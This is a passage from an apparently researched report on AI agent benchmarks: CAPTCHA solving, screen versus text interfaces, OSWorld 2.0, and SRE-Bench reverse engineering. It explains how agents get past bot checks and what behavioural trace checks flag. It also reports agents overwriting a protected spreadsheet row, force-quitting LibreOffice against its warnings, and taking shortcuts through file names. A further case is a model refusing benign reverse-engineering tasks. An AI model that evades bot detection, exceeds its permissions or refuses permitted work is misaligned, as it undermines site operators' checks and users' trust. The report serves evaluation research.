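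The weights are rough. Wu and colleagues got them by simulating a visitor who moves at random through a web graph from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Common Crawl builds the graph from links between sites, though Wu and colleagues describe it as browsing traffic. A heavily linked site therefore gets a high weight even if few people visit it.

The paper appeared in July 2026, but the general models in it date from 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best among them, with a weighted score of 40.2%. It solved 64% of the nine-picture grids but only 15% of the 16-square grids. A website gives no credit for a partly correct grid, but on a measure that does, Gemini scored 70% on the 16-square grids, so it usually chose most of the correct squares and got one or two wrong.

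The harness had a large effect. Agents built on Browser Use scored zero on six of the 18 types, including sliders and clicking in order. The harness numbers the elements on a page and treats a picture as one element, so the model cannot select or move anything inside it. These six are a third of the types but carry only about 8% of the weight, so they lower the weighted average much less than they would an unweighted one.

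Wu and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4 both ways, which makes it the clearest comparison. It scored 7.8% with numbered elements and 23.6% with a harness that moves a mouse over screenshots. A researcher who had tested only the first setup would have blamed the model for a weakness in the software around it.

### Claude Opus 4.6 on HLL

HLL, a benchmark from June 2026 by Song and colleagues (a different group from the one behind CAPTCHA-X), tests more recent models and varies the conditions one at a time. It has ten families of puzzles:

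- typing distorted text
- clicking objects in a photograph in a given order
- clicking icons in a given order
- dragging a slider until a gap closes
- dragging a jigsaw piece into place
- choosing the patch that completes a picture
- selecting all pictures of one category
- swapping misplaced tiles
- moving a piece to make five in a row
- solving a logic or arithmetic problem

Eight models worked through simulated web pages, seeing the updated page after each action. An attempt ended when the model submitted its answer or ran out of steps, attempts or time, with a generous limit of 20 minutes per puzzle. Each attempt gets a score of 1 or 0:

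```text
S = S_static × V
```

S_static is 1 if the final answer is correct. V is 1 if the action trace, the record of the agent's actions, passes a second check. In tests without this check, V is always 1. The two values are multiplied, so a correct answer with a rejected trace counts as a failure.

The trace check is one of three stressors. The second is distraction, in which the puzzle sits inside an ordinary-looking web page that may contain decoy buttons. The third is difficulty. A hard slider has a smaller handle and a tighter tolerance, for instance, and a hard tile puzzle has two swapped pairs instead of one. Only five families have hard versions and only eight have a trace check, so a fair comparison has to use the same families on clean pages. For Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest model on clean pages, the figures are:

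| Condition | Families | Score | Same families, clean pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean pages | 10 | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Distractions | 10 | 79.2% | 90.0% |
| Harder versions | 5 | 62.0% | 97.8% |
| Trace check | 8 | 23.8% | 88.0% |

The harder versions lowered Opus 4.6's score by about 36 points. A comparison with its overall average would suggest a drop of only 28, because it was better than average at these five families. On tile swapping, its score fell from 96.5% to 40.0%. The harder version required it to identify two pairs instead of one, and a mistake in either made the whole answer wrong.

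On clean pages, Opus 4.6 aligned 98% of sliders and placed 98% of jigsaw pieces, so the theory's prediction of trouble with precise placement was mostly wrong for this model on this benchmark. It did badly on the icons-in-order (55.5%) and five-in-a-row (63.0%) puzzles. The prediction fit other models better. GPT-5.4 solved 68.5% of sliders and Claude Sonnet 4.6 only 48.3%, though both transcribed all the text correctly.

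Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 73.8% on clean pages, GPT-5.4 70.0%, Grok 4 58.2% and Sonnet 4.6 35.4%. The remaining three models scored between 9.4% and 20.2%. Opus and Sonnet, both from Anthropic, were more than 50 points apart, so the Claude models differ too much for a single description of their CAPTCHA ability.

The effect of distractions is less certain than it appears in the table. GPT-5.4 averaged 70.4% with them, slightly more than without, because its slider score rose to 100%, even though its five-in-a-row score fell from 61.5% to 26.0%. Decoy buttons are unlikely to make a slider easier, so the change in page layout may have helped, or scores may vary a lot from run to run. An 11-point fall for one model is therefore weak evidence about distractions in general, whereas the drop on harder versions is large and affects all five leading models.

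HLL has no human baseline. Many people may also fail the harder versions, especially the image grids with distant or atypical examples, so a model's low score on them doesn't show that they would make good CAPTCHAs.

### What the trace check measures

The rules depend on the puzzle. For sliders and jigsaws, the trace must contain a real drag that covers enough distance without sudden jumps. For ordered clicks, the clicks must not land at implausibly similar offsets from the centres of their targets. In selection puzzles, the check rejects an agent that keeps repeating the same wrong choice. In tile and board puzzles, it rejects any move that changes more of the board than a legal move could.

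An agent can therefore solve a puzzle correctly and still fail because its actions were too regular. If it hits the exact centre of every target, its offset is always zero, which is the kind of pattern the rule detects. Opus 4.6's score on objects in a photograph fell from 96.5% to 8.8%, which fits this explanation, but the published scores don't show which rule rejected each attempt.

The result can also depend on the harness. If the harness performs a drag as one jump from start to finish, the trace contains no movement in between, even if the model chose the right end point. The harness can't fully explain the HLL results, because Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 48% of sliders and Opus 4.6 passed 10% in the same environment. Gemini had the best average with the check, 45.0%, ahead of GPT-5.4 with 26.3%.

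The check may not account for all of Opus 4.6's fall from 88.0% to 23.8%, because Song and colleagues used separate runs with and without it. That is why GPT-5.4 could solve 50.3% of tile puzzles with the check and 36.5% without it, even though under the formula S can never exceed S_static for the same attempts. If Opus 4.6 answered as accurately in the second set of runs as in the first, the check rejected about 73% of its correct answers. If it gave more wrong answers the second time, the check rejected a smaller share.

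Unlike the background checks on a commercial service, this check does not use the browser, the account or the network address, and Song and colleagues say that HLL does not reproduce full commercial bot detection. The study had no human participants, so it is also unknown how many people the check would reject. The 88.0% is the better guide to whether Opus 4.6 could solve these puzzles, because the 23.8% mainly measures whether it solved them in a way that these particular rules accept.

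### Four kinds of failure

Benchmarks categorize failures differently, and HLL uses eight categories for clean pages alone. Most failures fall into four groups: misreading the puzzle, clicking imprecisely, losing track of the puzzle's state and choosing the wrong strategy.

In a MirrorCAPTCHA puzzle, a model had to pick the one square in a 3×3 grid that showed two identical objects. It wrongly identified the middle square as the match and clicked it. Wu and colleagues attribute the error to difficulty with abstract icons and describe the choice as a guess. Models can also misread a puzzle's layout. In CAPTCHA-X, some models mistook a 5×5 Gobang board for a 3×3 or 8×8 one, so even careful reasoning was about the wrong board.

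Imprecise clicking is a different kind of failure, in which the model understands the puzzle but clicks in the wrong place. In another MirrorCAPTCHA puzzle, the model had to click the object that didn't belong with the rest. It correctly picked out a truck among what it took to be pineapples, but clicked just outside the truck. In *Open CaptchaWorld*, o3 understood that it had to place a dot at the end of a path but repeatedly clicked near the centre of the picture. Wang and colleagues found a related error in a test without a mouse, where GPT-5 described the right region but gave coordinates that contradicted its description.

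Agents can lose track of a task's state, including what they have already done. In MirrorCAPTCHA, Claude Sonnet 4 running with numbered elements got stuck on the image grids because it kept reading and rewriting its notes. In HLL, agents forgot which targets they had already selected, repeated finished steps or submitted too early. Some noticed that an attempt had failed but then sent the same outdated answer again.

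In one example of a wrong strategy, o3 tried to solve an object-matching puzzle in *Open CaptchaWorld* from the image file names and HTML text instead of the images. A similar shortcut had worked in the reverse-engineering test described earlier, but here the names didn't contain the answer.

Failures change in kind as models improve. Song and colleagues report that the weaker models in HLL misread text and categories, mid-range models often found the right target but clicked in the wrong place, and the strongest failed mainly when they had to maintain an order or restore a picture over several actions. The scores of Opus 4.6 fit this pattern, since its two weak families both involve several dependent choices.

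These groups are useful for choosing a remedy, but they don't measure how common each kind of failure is, since the researchers mostly describe representative cases and don't count them. One case can also belong to two groups. A model that misreads a board will click in the wrong place, and it's impossible to tell from the distance between the click and the target whether the model misread the board or misplaced the click. The model's written reasoning helps to distinguish the two errors, though it may not accurately describe how the model reached its answer.

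### What specialised solvers add

Some researchers have built systems specifically for CAPTCHAs, by organising existing models differently or by training new ones. In Halligan, by Xiwen Teoh and colleagues, a vision-language model plans the actions in the browser. *Reasoning under Vision* reports that Halligan scored 92% on Gobang and 68% on reCAPTCHA grids, compared with 48% and 57% for Gemini 2.5 Pro alone. Both scored 46% on icon puzzles, so the extra planning helped with only some types of puzzle.

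The CAPTCHA-X researchers also built a solver from existing models. It first turns a grid puzzle into symbols, or locates the objects in a picture, then reasons about this description, checks the reasoning for contradictions and produces the clicks. With o3 as the underlying model, the solver averaged 78.4% across the seven categories, compared with 11.9% when o3 simply wrote out its reasoning and gave coordinates. Since o3 received no further training, it must already have had some understanding of most of the puzzles it failed, and it evidently needed help turning that understanding into positions on the screen.

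The solver's published average of 83.9% is slightly inflated because it uses the better of two versions for each puzzle category. A bigger problem is that plain Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 0 on hCaptcha in the comparison but 81% in the main results. The main results make it more likely that the solver's 94% is a modest improvement than an enormous one.

It also solved 85% of click-in-order puzzles from Open CaptchaWorld. Wang and colleagues had found an average success rate below 20% for this type and recommended it as a model for more robust CAPTCHAs. Plain Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 55% on it in the CAPTCHA-X comparison, so part of the disagreement probably comes from how the two groups set up and scored the puzzles. A website would still be unwise to rely on a puzzle just because general models failed it in one experiment.

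Training greatly improves a model's performance on the types of puzzle it is trained on. Wu, Hu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model, Ovis2-Agent-CAPTCHA-8B, on 370,000 synthetic puzzles and a small number of recorded computer-use sessions. It reached a weighted score of 49.6% on MirrorCAPTCHA, compared with 40.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Nearly all of the lead came from the 16-square grids, where it solved 45% and Gemini solved 15%. It solved 7% of the puzzles that involve matching one picture to another, a type not listed for its training, while Gemini solved 31%.

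UI-TARS, an open model trained to operate graphical interfaces in general, had almost the opposite strengths and weaknesses. It solved 80% of the simplest sliders, in which the visitor moves a block to the end of a track, while the CAPTCHA-trained model solved 20%. But it solved only 5% of the 16-square grids, and its weighted score was 25.9% even though it has nine times as many parameters as the CAPTCHA-trained model. Skill with a mouse evidently isn't enough for puzzles that require judging which squares contain a sliver of the object. Neither model solved any of the puzzles that required dragging a piece to its place in a larger picture.

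Fine-tuning has limits even with plenty of examples. A small 2025 model in MCA-Bench was fine-tuned to find misplaced tiles but solved only 1.5% of those puzzles. Opus 4.6 later solved 96.5% of similar puzzles in HLL, and the researchers did not report training it on CAPTCHAs. The two versions of the puzzle differ, so the scores don't measure progress exactly, but a better general model can sometimes do more than specialised training.

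### From a simulated puzzle to a live service

A benchmark starts with the puzzle already on the screen, but a visitor to a live website may never see one. Wu, Hu and colleagues noticed that ordinary logins and registrations sometimes didn't trigger a CAPTCHA because the sites hadn't flagged them as suspicious. They used autonomous agents partly because agents were more likely to trigger one. So a model that solves 64% of image grids in the laboratory won't necessarily get through 64% of logins. It may get through many without seeing a puzzle, or select all the right squares and still fail because the service flags its browser as suspicious.

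Laboratory tests are also more lenient than live services. HLL allows 20 minutes for a puzzle, while a commercial service can let a puzzle expire much sooner and block a visitor after repeated mistakes. Saved puzzles also stay the same, whereas an operator can change the pictures, the error tolerance or the type of puzzle once programs start to succeed. Published puzzles and answers may end up in the training data of later models, which would raise their benchmark scores but not their success on new puzzles.

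Finally, the prompt for *Open CaptchaWorld* gave each model permission by telling it that it was an autonomous CAPTCHA solver and should solve as many as it could. A commercial agent that pauses at the same puzzle and asks its user for help would score zero on such a test, even if the underlying model could solve the puzzle.

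## Laboratory tests of OCR and graphical control

Giving an agent a screen and a mouse now removes most of the barrier to using ordinary interfaces, such as menus, forms and office programs. The best models can usually find a small button in a screenshot, and in one controlled test a model did about as well by clicking as by calling the same functions in code. Early tests that relied on OCR text gave much poorer results. Agents still struggle with controls that move, and with long tasks in which they can operate every program but lose track of what the user asked for.

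### Two routes to the same click

Suppose an agent has to press the trash-can icon in a mail program. In the text design, software first turns the screen into a list. An OCR program finds the words, an icon detector finds the symbols, and the harness gives each item a number and a position. If the mail program supplies an accessibility tree, the harness can build the list from that instead. The language model then receives lines like these:

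```text
[14] text "Inbox (3)" at (92, 210)
[15] icon "trash can" at (640, 88)
[16] text "Reply" at (702, 88)
```

The model outputs "click 15", and the harness looks up the position and moves the mouse there. The model never has to produce a coordinate, so it can't be off by a few pixels. But it can only choose from the list. If the detector misses the trash can or labels it "cup", the model may have no way to find it.

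The numbered boxes described earlier combine the two designs. *ScienceBoard* (2025), a benchmark for scientific software, calls this combination set-of-marks. The harness takes the boxes from the accessibility tree, so an element missing from the tree gets no number.

In the visual design, the harness sends the model only the screenshot. The model divides the image into small squares, converts them into a form it can process together with the words of the task, and answers with coordinates, such as (640, 88), where the harness then clicks. This design does not rely on a list of screen elements, which could be incomplete, but the model has to recognise the icon and place a point inside it.

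### Why the field moved to coordinates

Early vision models processed images at too low a resolution for screenshots. At 224 by 224 pixels, a model can make out the layout of a page but not its small print. *CogAgent* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2023) explains why a sharper image takes much more computation. When divided into squares of 14 by 14 pixels, an image 224 pixels wide and high has 16 × 16 = 256 squares, and one of 1,120 pixels has 80 × 80 = 6,400. The model compares every square with every other, so 25 times as many squares require about 625 times as many comparisons. The CogAgent model, which has 18 billion parameters, therefore passes a small copy of the screenshot through its main network and a large copy through a much smaller one that specialises in text.

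Hong and colleagues tested CogAgent on Mind2Web, a set of recorded tasks from 137 websites in which the model has to predict the next action. CogAgent got 58.2% of the steps right from screenshots. The best text model, LLaMA2-70B, got 54.4% from cleaned-up HTML after training on the same tasks. The gap was much wider on Android tasks, where the text models received OCR output and icon names instead of HTML. LLaMA2-7B scored 28.4% there and CogAgent scored 76.9%.

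The two models in the Android test differ in size and training as well as in input, so the OCR model's large loss may not be due to OCR alone. The scores also understate how often the models were right. Hong and colleagues rechecked hundreds of CogAgent's supposed errors and judged more than 40% of them correct, because a phone often offers several ways to reach the same goal.

In experiments comparing versions of CogAgent, raising the resolution from 224 to 1,120 pixels improved its score on questions about documents from 28.6 to 74.1, but its Mind2Web score only from 34.6 to 41.4. Adding training data about web pages and the positions of things in images then raised the Mind2Web score to 54.2. Evidently the model had to learn where things were on the screen as well as how to read it.

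Gou and colleagues concentrated on that skill. In their design, a general model such as GPT-4o receives the screenshot and writes a description of the target, for example "the trash-can icon to the left of Reply". A separate 7-billion-parameter model, UGround, converts the description into pixel coordinates. Most of its training data came from web pages, because a browser can provide both an element's appearance and its exact position. This let the researchers collect 10 million elements from 1.3 million screenshots with little human labelling.

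ScreenSpot is a test with 1,272 instructions and a marked target for each. GPT-4o hit 18.3% of the targets, CogAgent 47.4% and UGround 73.3%. A later version of UGround reached 89.4%. On desktop screens, CogAgent found 74.2% of text targets but only 20.0% of icons and other controls. OCR could have helped with the text, but CogAgent was already much better at finding text than icons and other controls.

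When GPT-4o described the targets and UGround located them, the pair scored 81.4%. GPT-4o could therefore usually identify what to click and describe it well enough for another model to find. Its low score when working alone came mostly from failing to work out the target's position on the screen.

The strongest systems no longer need the separate pointing model. *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026) describes the change to a single general model that writes click coordinates as ordinary text, without numbered boxes or a second model. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 92.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro, a harder test that uses professional software. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 76.9%.

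### Changing only the input

If vision models had made text descriptions redundant, adding an accessibility tree to the screenshot should make no difference. *ProjGuard* (2026), a study of safety monitoring, includes a comparison in which the model stays the same and only the input changes. The figures are the share of tasks completed:

| Input | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | 59.0% | 61.5% |
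| Screenshot and accessibility tree | 59.0% | 68.0% |
| Set-of-marks | 56.4% | 56.4% |

The tree raised Opus 4.5's score by 6.5 points but did not improve GPT-5.2's. Both models scored lowest with numbered boxes, even though researchers had introduced them to help models find their targets. One possible reason is that the labels covered one another, as Vardanyan saw on dense calendars. The table gives no margins of error, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

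A test in the other direction started with the tree and added a screenshot. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025), which is mainly about attacks on agents, reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 13 of 104 tasks in a calendar application with the tree alone and 9 of 105 with both. The difference is well within chance, but there were too few successes to rule out an effect. The results are compatible with a change from adding the screenshot of between a loss of about 12 percentage points and a gain of about 4. The model failed nearly 90% of the tasks overall, so it probably has problems that neither input solves.

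How much a second channel helps therefore depends on the model and the program. A tree is most useful when its labels are complete and the model points inaccurately. In the opposite case, described in the previous section, Claude Sonnet 4 did much better on CAPTCHAs with a mouse than with numbered elements.

None of these comparisons tests the same model with and without OCR output added to the screenshot. The OCR output would probably add little for the strongest models, since several of them transcribed warped text perfectly in HLL. It might still help with tiny print, because an OCR program can read the full-size screenshot before the harness shrinks it for the model.

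### Clicking compared with commands

An agent could also avoid the screen altogether and control a program through code. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GUI vs. CLI*, gave agents 440 desktop tasks in 18 applications, such as renaming tracks in an audio editor. One group of agents received screenshots and could only click, drag and type. The other worked from a command line (CLI), using a library of ready-made commands for each application. Both groups had the same goals and starting files, and a program checked the final result in the same way. Three models took part in both groups:

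| Model | Mouse and keyboard | Commands |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 24.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.9% | 24.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.1% | 25.2% |

The command-line agents had to use the supplied commands and could not edit files directly or write their own programs. Those commands could satisfy only 37.6% of the individual checks. GPT-5.5, which Zhou and colleagues tested only with commands, passed 48.2% of the tasks. After they added the missing commands, it passed 69.3%, higher than any score with a mouse. They treat 69.3% as an upper bound because they consulted the checks while adding the commands.

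Like a list of screen elements, the command library is useful only if someone has included the function the agent needs. A graphical interface usually offers everything the application can do, because human users depend on it.

*OpenComputer* (2026) found a similar pattern on 343 tasks its researchers selected as suitable for both methods. Working through the screen, GPT-5.4 passed 75.2% of them, more than the command-line agent Claude Code, but took 288 seconds per task to Claude Code's 141. Sonnet 4.6 took 622 seconds through the screen. Zhou and colleagues adapted their tasks from OpenComputer, so the two findings aren't fully independent.

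The ranking reversed on phones in *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026), where every command-line agent beat every graphical agent on 45 tasks. The largest gaps were in tasks that involved ranking or filtering many items, where one command can replace a lot of scrolling. The researchers chose the 45 tasks because they favoured the command line. The command-line agents also used large models such as Claude Opus 4.7, while the graphical agents used much smaller ones, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap came from the interface.

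Aggarwal and Welleck came closest to isolating the effect of the interface. They built software for four tasks, including moving through a 3D building and marking objects in a video, and offered the same operations either as on-screen controls or as text commands. Each comparison used the same model from Google's Gemini Flash series. Scores with the on-screen controls were 1.3 and 1.4 points higher on two tasks and 1.2 and 4.0 points lower on the others, so clicking in itself reduces a good model's accuracy only a little. But the researchers designed the screens for an agent, with accommodations that commercial software rarely offers. In the 3D viewer, for example, the agent could move a set distance by pressing a button, and each operation finished before the next began.

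Agents that are free to choose often combine the two methods, and each has risks. In one purchase-order task in OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of long office tasks, GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet file directly and overwrote a protected row. Opus 4.7 worked more through the visible program and kept the spreadsheet intact, but it missed an approval that arrived in a message.

### What the OSWorld scores measure

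OSWorld is the usual test of general computer use. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) describes the procedure for each OSWorld task. Researchers restore a virtual computer to a saved state, with certain files and windows open, and give the agent an instruction. The agent uses the mouse and keyboard until it finishes or runs out of steps, and a script then checks the state of the computer. When the benchmark appeared in 2024, people completed about 72% of the tasks and the best agent about 12%. Claude Opus 4.8 now scores 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, a revised version.

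The typical OSWorld task takes a person about two minutes. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) replaced these with 108 tasks that take a median of 1.6 hours. In one, the agent has to submit an expense claim through an old company portal. It must read the policy, find the right amounts among receipts and bank records, recover an employee number from an earlier report, and change its plan when a new email arrives.

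Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of these tasks, the best result in the paper. OpenAI reports 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra. The two percentages measure different things, so they don't show that agents became three and a half times better in a few months.

Each task has a score *s* between 0 and 1, based on an average of 27 checkpoints. *RSIAgent* (2026), which uses the same benchmark, gives the formulas for combining the scores of *N* tasks:

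```text
partial score   = 100 × (s₁ + s₂ + ... + s_N) / N
full completion = 100 × (number of tasks with s = 1) / N
```

Opus 4.8 had a full completion rate of 20.6% and a partial score of 54.8%. Astra's 72.6% is a partial score, and OpenAI's announcement doesn't give a full completion rate. Astra can't have completed more than 72.6% of the tasks, because each completed task adds a full point to the total, but it could have completed far fewer. An agent that earns 0.9 on every task has a partial score of 90% and a full completion rate of zero.

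The tasks differ too. XLANG Lab ran all 108 from the June 2026 release, while OpenAI ran only the tasks in the August release that work without internet access. *RSIAgent* counts 82 of these. Even the two partial scores, 54.8% and 72.6%, therefore don't measure progress cleanly. It is fairer to compare Astra with other models on the August set, where Claude Opus 5 scored 70.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7%. Astra leads Opus 5 by 2.4 points, according to OpenAI's own figures.

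OpenAI estimates from simulated response times that Astra takes roughly 40 minutes per task and Sol roughly 75. These estimates don't show that Astra works faster than a person who needs 1.6 hours, because the person finishes the task and the human figure covers all 108 tasks.

Trouble with the graphical interface explains only some of the failures in *OSWorld 2.0*. XLANG Lab concludes that agents mostly operated the programs competently but dropped instructions, missed new messages, guessed when they should have asked the user, and submitted work without checking it. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 fully completed 20% to 24% of tasks that take a person under 45 minutes, and none that take more than 163 minutes. This agrees with the prediction that errors compound. The agents also did little to prevent this, spending less than 7% of their effort on recovery and repair.

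Task length only partly explains why agents find tasks hard. Of the tasks a person can finish in under half an hour, only 11.1% were easy for agents and 44.4% were hard. XLANG Lab attributes much of this difficulty to tasks that need quick reactions or careful checking of the finished work.

### A close button that moves

One of these tasks involves booking a trip on a website called TravelHub, where a promotional pop-up drifts across the page. A person can close it easily. *OSWorld 2.0* describes a case in which the agent saw the close button in its screenshot, but the pop-up had moved by the time it clicked.

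Some made-up numbers show why better vision doesn't help. Suppose the button is 24 pixels wide, moves at 40 pixels per second, and is at *x* = 800 when the harness takes the screenshot. If the model needs five seconds to respond, the button will be at *x* = 1,000. The model could identify the centre of the button perfectly and still miss by 200 pixels. A click on the centre only works if

```text
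speed × delay < half the button's width
```

which here means responding within 0.3 seconds. An agent could take two screenshots, estimate the speed and aim ahead, but this requires the pop-up to move steadily and the agent to know its own delay. It would also have to understand what changed between the screenshots. Pillai, Nayak and Chen (2026), in *Desktop-Delta Bench*, built a test for that skill because existing benchmarks mostly measure whether an agent finishes a task or finds a target in a single image.

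When the model works from text, the result depends on how the text was produced. OCR has the same problem as the screenshot, because it returns the position of the "×" at the moment of capture. The DOM or the accessibility tree could work better if the pop-up is made of normal web elements, because the tree then contains something like `button "Close"` with a reference. The model chooses the reference, and the harness can get the button's current position from the browser just before clicking, so the model's five seconds of thinking hardly matter.

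This solution fails if the button is an unlabelled image, if the pop-up is drawn on a canvas, or if the harness waits for an element to stop moving before clicking it. XLANG Lab gave the agents only screenshots, so it did not measure the tree's expected advantage. Only six of the 108 tasks have a continuously changing screen, so the benchmark is a weak guide to how often agents would meet this problem.

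Even static pop-ups can cause trouble. One agent in OSWorld 2.0 could see an unexpected prompt in LibreOffice but misjudged how to respond. It repeatedly force-quit the program and ignored its warnings about recovering documents.

### Canvases, small targets and drags

Screenshots show what is drawn on a canvas, while the DOM usually doesn't, but agents still have difficulty with drawing and image editors. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, GPT-5.4 worked through the screen and passed 88.2% of tasks in Chrome but 47.1% in the image and diagram editors GIMP, Krita and draw.io. GPT-5.5 passed 54.9% of tasks in those editors using commands that create shapes, labels and connectors directly.

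These results don't separate mistakes in the drawing area from mistakes in the menus, and the percentages imply that there were only 17 Chrome tasks. A review of 80 of GPT-5.4's failed tasks across all applications found that 38.7% of the failures came from not finding the right control. In the other 61.3%, the agent got the procedure wrong, for example by leaving out a confirmation or stopping too early, and better pointing would not fix most of those failures.

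Small targets are less of a problem now than they were for CogAgent, but the remaining errors matter in a long task. If each click succeeded independently at Astra's ScreenSpot-Pro rate of 92.7%, Astra would get ten in a row right 47% of the time. At GPT-5.6 Sol's 76.9%, the chance would be 7%. The odds are better in real tasks, because most targets are easier and an agent can often see that it missed and try again.

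Dragging is harder than clicking because the agent needs two accurate positions. If it gets each right 95% of the time, about 90% of drags will succeed. For example, an agent might trim a clip in a video editor by dragging the clip's edge along a timeline. If the editor draws the timeline on a canvas, the accessibility tree doesn't include the edge, but an agent using screenshots can see it. If the harness has separate actions for pressing and releasing the mouse, the agent can also stop partway to check its position. Otherwise it has to choose the end point in advance.

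Agents may avoid a video editor's timeline altogether. In one *OSWorld 2.0* task, they inferred the edit from still frames and assembled the video with simple commands, which lost the timeline's structure and the timing of the transitions. This was a failure in video editing, but the task doesn't measure how well the agents could drag.

### What a sandbox leaves out

XLANG Lab hosts its own copies of 31 web services, including email, banking and team chat. The copies keep every attempt comparable, and *OSWorld 2.0* lists avoiding layout changes and anti-bot blocks among the reasons for using them. An agent can therefore get a high score without passing an outside website's bot checks. OpenAI's figure for Astra is even further removed from the live web because it comes from the offline set, which leaves out every task that needs an internet connection.

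A language model also stands in for the human user, answering the agent's requests for missing information at once from a fixed set of facts. A real user may be away from the computer, refuse to hand over a bank password or approve the wrong request. Developers' rules can also differ between tests and products. OpenAI ran its tests in a research environment or through its programming interface, and it warns that the results may differ slightly from those of ChatGPT, which has different system instructions and tools.

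## Laboratory tests on compiled programs

An agent with a decompiler can read a compiled binary as text, but thousands of lines with no comments and often no names are still difficult to understand. On SRE-Bench, a private reverse-engineering test from 2026, GPT-6 Astra fully solved 88% of binaries per attempt with its safeguards and spending limits switched off. Every other model, tested under ordinary conditions, solved less than a third. Scores on other tests can be much higher, often because the programs are tiny or may have appeared in the models' training data.

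### From bytes to a tested guess

Language models rarely work on the raw bytes. *REBENCH* (Won, Jin and colleagues, 2026), which tests how well models recover names and types, gives them assembly or decompiled code because raw binary code carries no explicit meaning for them. Assembly is the text form of machine instructions. For the login function shown earlier, a disassembler turns the bytes `83 FF 03` into `cmp edi, 3`, which compares the input with 3. A decompiler combines several such instructions into one line.

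Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Reveree*, divide the rest of the work into stages, based on studies of human analysts:

1. Identify the file type, the processor and any protection.
2. Disassemble or decompile the program.
3. Follow the branches that control what it does.
4. Recognise the main algorithm and, if possible, name it.
5. State the conditions that a valid input must meet.
6. Write a script that produces such an input.
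7. Run it and check the answer.

They count eight stages because they score recognising an algorithm and naming it separately. In practice an agent moves back and forth between them. Suppose it has a program that compresses files into a private format, and the decompiler prints this line (made up for illustration):

```c
*(out + 4) = strlen(param_1);
```

Suppose an agent guesses that the fifth byte of every archive holds the length of the file name. To test this, it compresses `a.txt` and `notes.txt` and looks at the fifth byte of each archive. If the values are 5 and 9, the guess is probably right. If they are 6 and 10, the program counts something extra, and the agent has to read the function again. David and Gervais (2026), in *CrackMeBench*, tell their agents to treat all decompiler output as a hypothesis, since decompilers make mistakes.

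An agent can do every step of the analysis from a terminal, so it does not need to click accurately or pass a website's bot checks. It can run Ghidra without the graphical interface, pause the program in a debugger to inspect its memory, or record the program's requests to the operating system.

An agent can't simply read all of a decompiled program. At ten tokens a line, a program of 17,000 lines would take 170,000 tokens to read once, and decompiled code is often longer than the original. The agent has to decide which functions matter before it understands them.

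### How SRE-Bench works

Spence and colleagues built SRE-Bench from 19 programs that they wrote from scratch and keep private, averaging about 16,900 lines of code. The work took more than 5,000 hours of experts' time. The programs come in five kinds, and each sets six tasks that a program can grade automatically:

| Program | What the agent has to do |
|---|---|
| Network client | Work out a private message format and communicate with a live server |
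| Terminal game | Trigger six hidden behaviours that never occur in normal play |
| File compressor | Write a decoder that restores six archives exactly |
| Simulated malware | Write a tool that removes its effects and leaves other data alone |
| Device firmware | Work out how to operate a simulated, locked-down chip |

The simulated malware is harmless by design. It can't leave its test environment or encrypt real data.

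The researchers compiled eight unprotected versions, with different settings, and eight protected versions of each of the 16 non-firmware programs. The three firmware programs have two versions each, bringing the total to 262 binaries and 1,572 tasks. The protected versions combine 44 mechanisms that make analysis slower or more confusing. As far as the researchers know, more than half of these mechanisms have no public implementation.

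One mechanism encrypts the program in small blocks and decrypts each block only when the program needs it. Another checks for a debugger and mixes the result into the decryption key, so someone watching the program in a debugger sees meaningless code, and the program neither quits nor shows an error message.

Three of the twelve authors work at OpenAI or Anthropic, whose models took the top places. Two more list Google DeepMind as an affiliation, which had no model in the test. Because the binaries are private, outsiders can't check the grading, although they can ask the researchers to run other models. The secrecy is reasonable because it keeps the answers out of training data, but an independent replication would make the results more convincing.

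### Results with safeguards on

In the standard setting, eight models used the same simple harness, with safeguards turned on for the models that had them. Each run had a limit of 500 steps and six hours. A binary counts as fully solved only if the agent completes all six tasks.

| Model | Binaries graded | Fully solved, of those graded | Fully solved, of all 262 | Mean score out of 6 | Cost per binary |
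|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 181 | 82.3% | 56.9% | 5.55 | $13.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 254 | 31.5% | 30.5% | 3.69 | $42.50 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 223 | 26.9% | 22.9% | 2.58 | $34.70 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 256 | 12.5% | 12.2% | 1.91 | $23.60 |
| GPT-5.5 | 262 | 3.8% | 3.8% | 1.02 | $17.80 |

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Grok 4.5 and GLM-5.2 each solved fewer than 1%.

Spence and colleagues calculate their scores from graded runs only, leaving out those in which the model refused for safety reasons or filled its context window, the limited amount of text it can process at once. This affects Astra's score most, because Astra often refused even though the tasks don't involve attacking anything. Across all 262 binaries, Astra produced a full solution for about 57%.

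Astra's missing results also aren't a random sample. None of its runs on games or firmware produced a grade, and those two groups account for 70 of the 81 missing binaries. Games later turned out to be its weakest category, so the 82.3% is probably somewhat higher than Astra would have scored on the full set. But a refusal doesn't measure ability. The agent stopped at these binaries because of its developer's rules, as agents do at some login pages.

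### Four attempts without the usual limits

OpenAI's and Anthropic's models also ran in an internal setting that customers can't use, without cyber safeguards or a budget cap. The OpenAI models worked in Codex and the Anthropic models in Claude Code, the two companies' own coding agents. Each model made four attempts at every binary at its highest level of reasoning effort:

| Model | Solved per attempt (pass@1) | Solved at least once in four (pass@4) |
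|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.0% | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 82.1% | 98.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | 56.8% | 72.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.8% | 68.7% |
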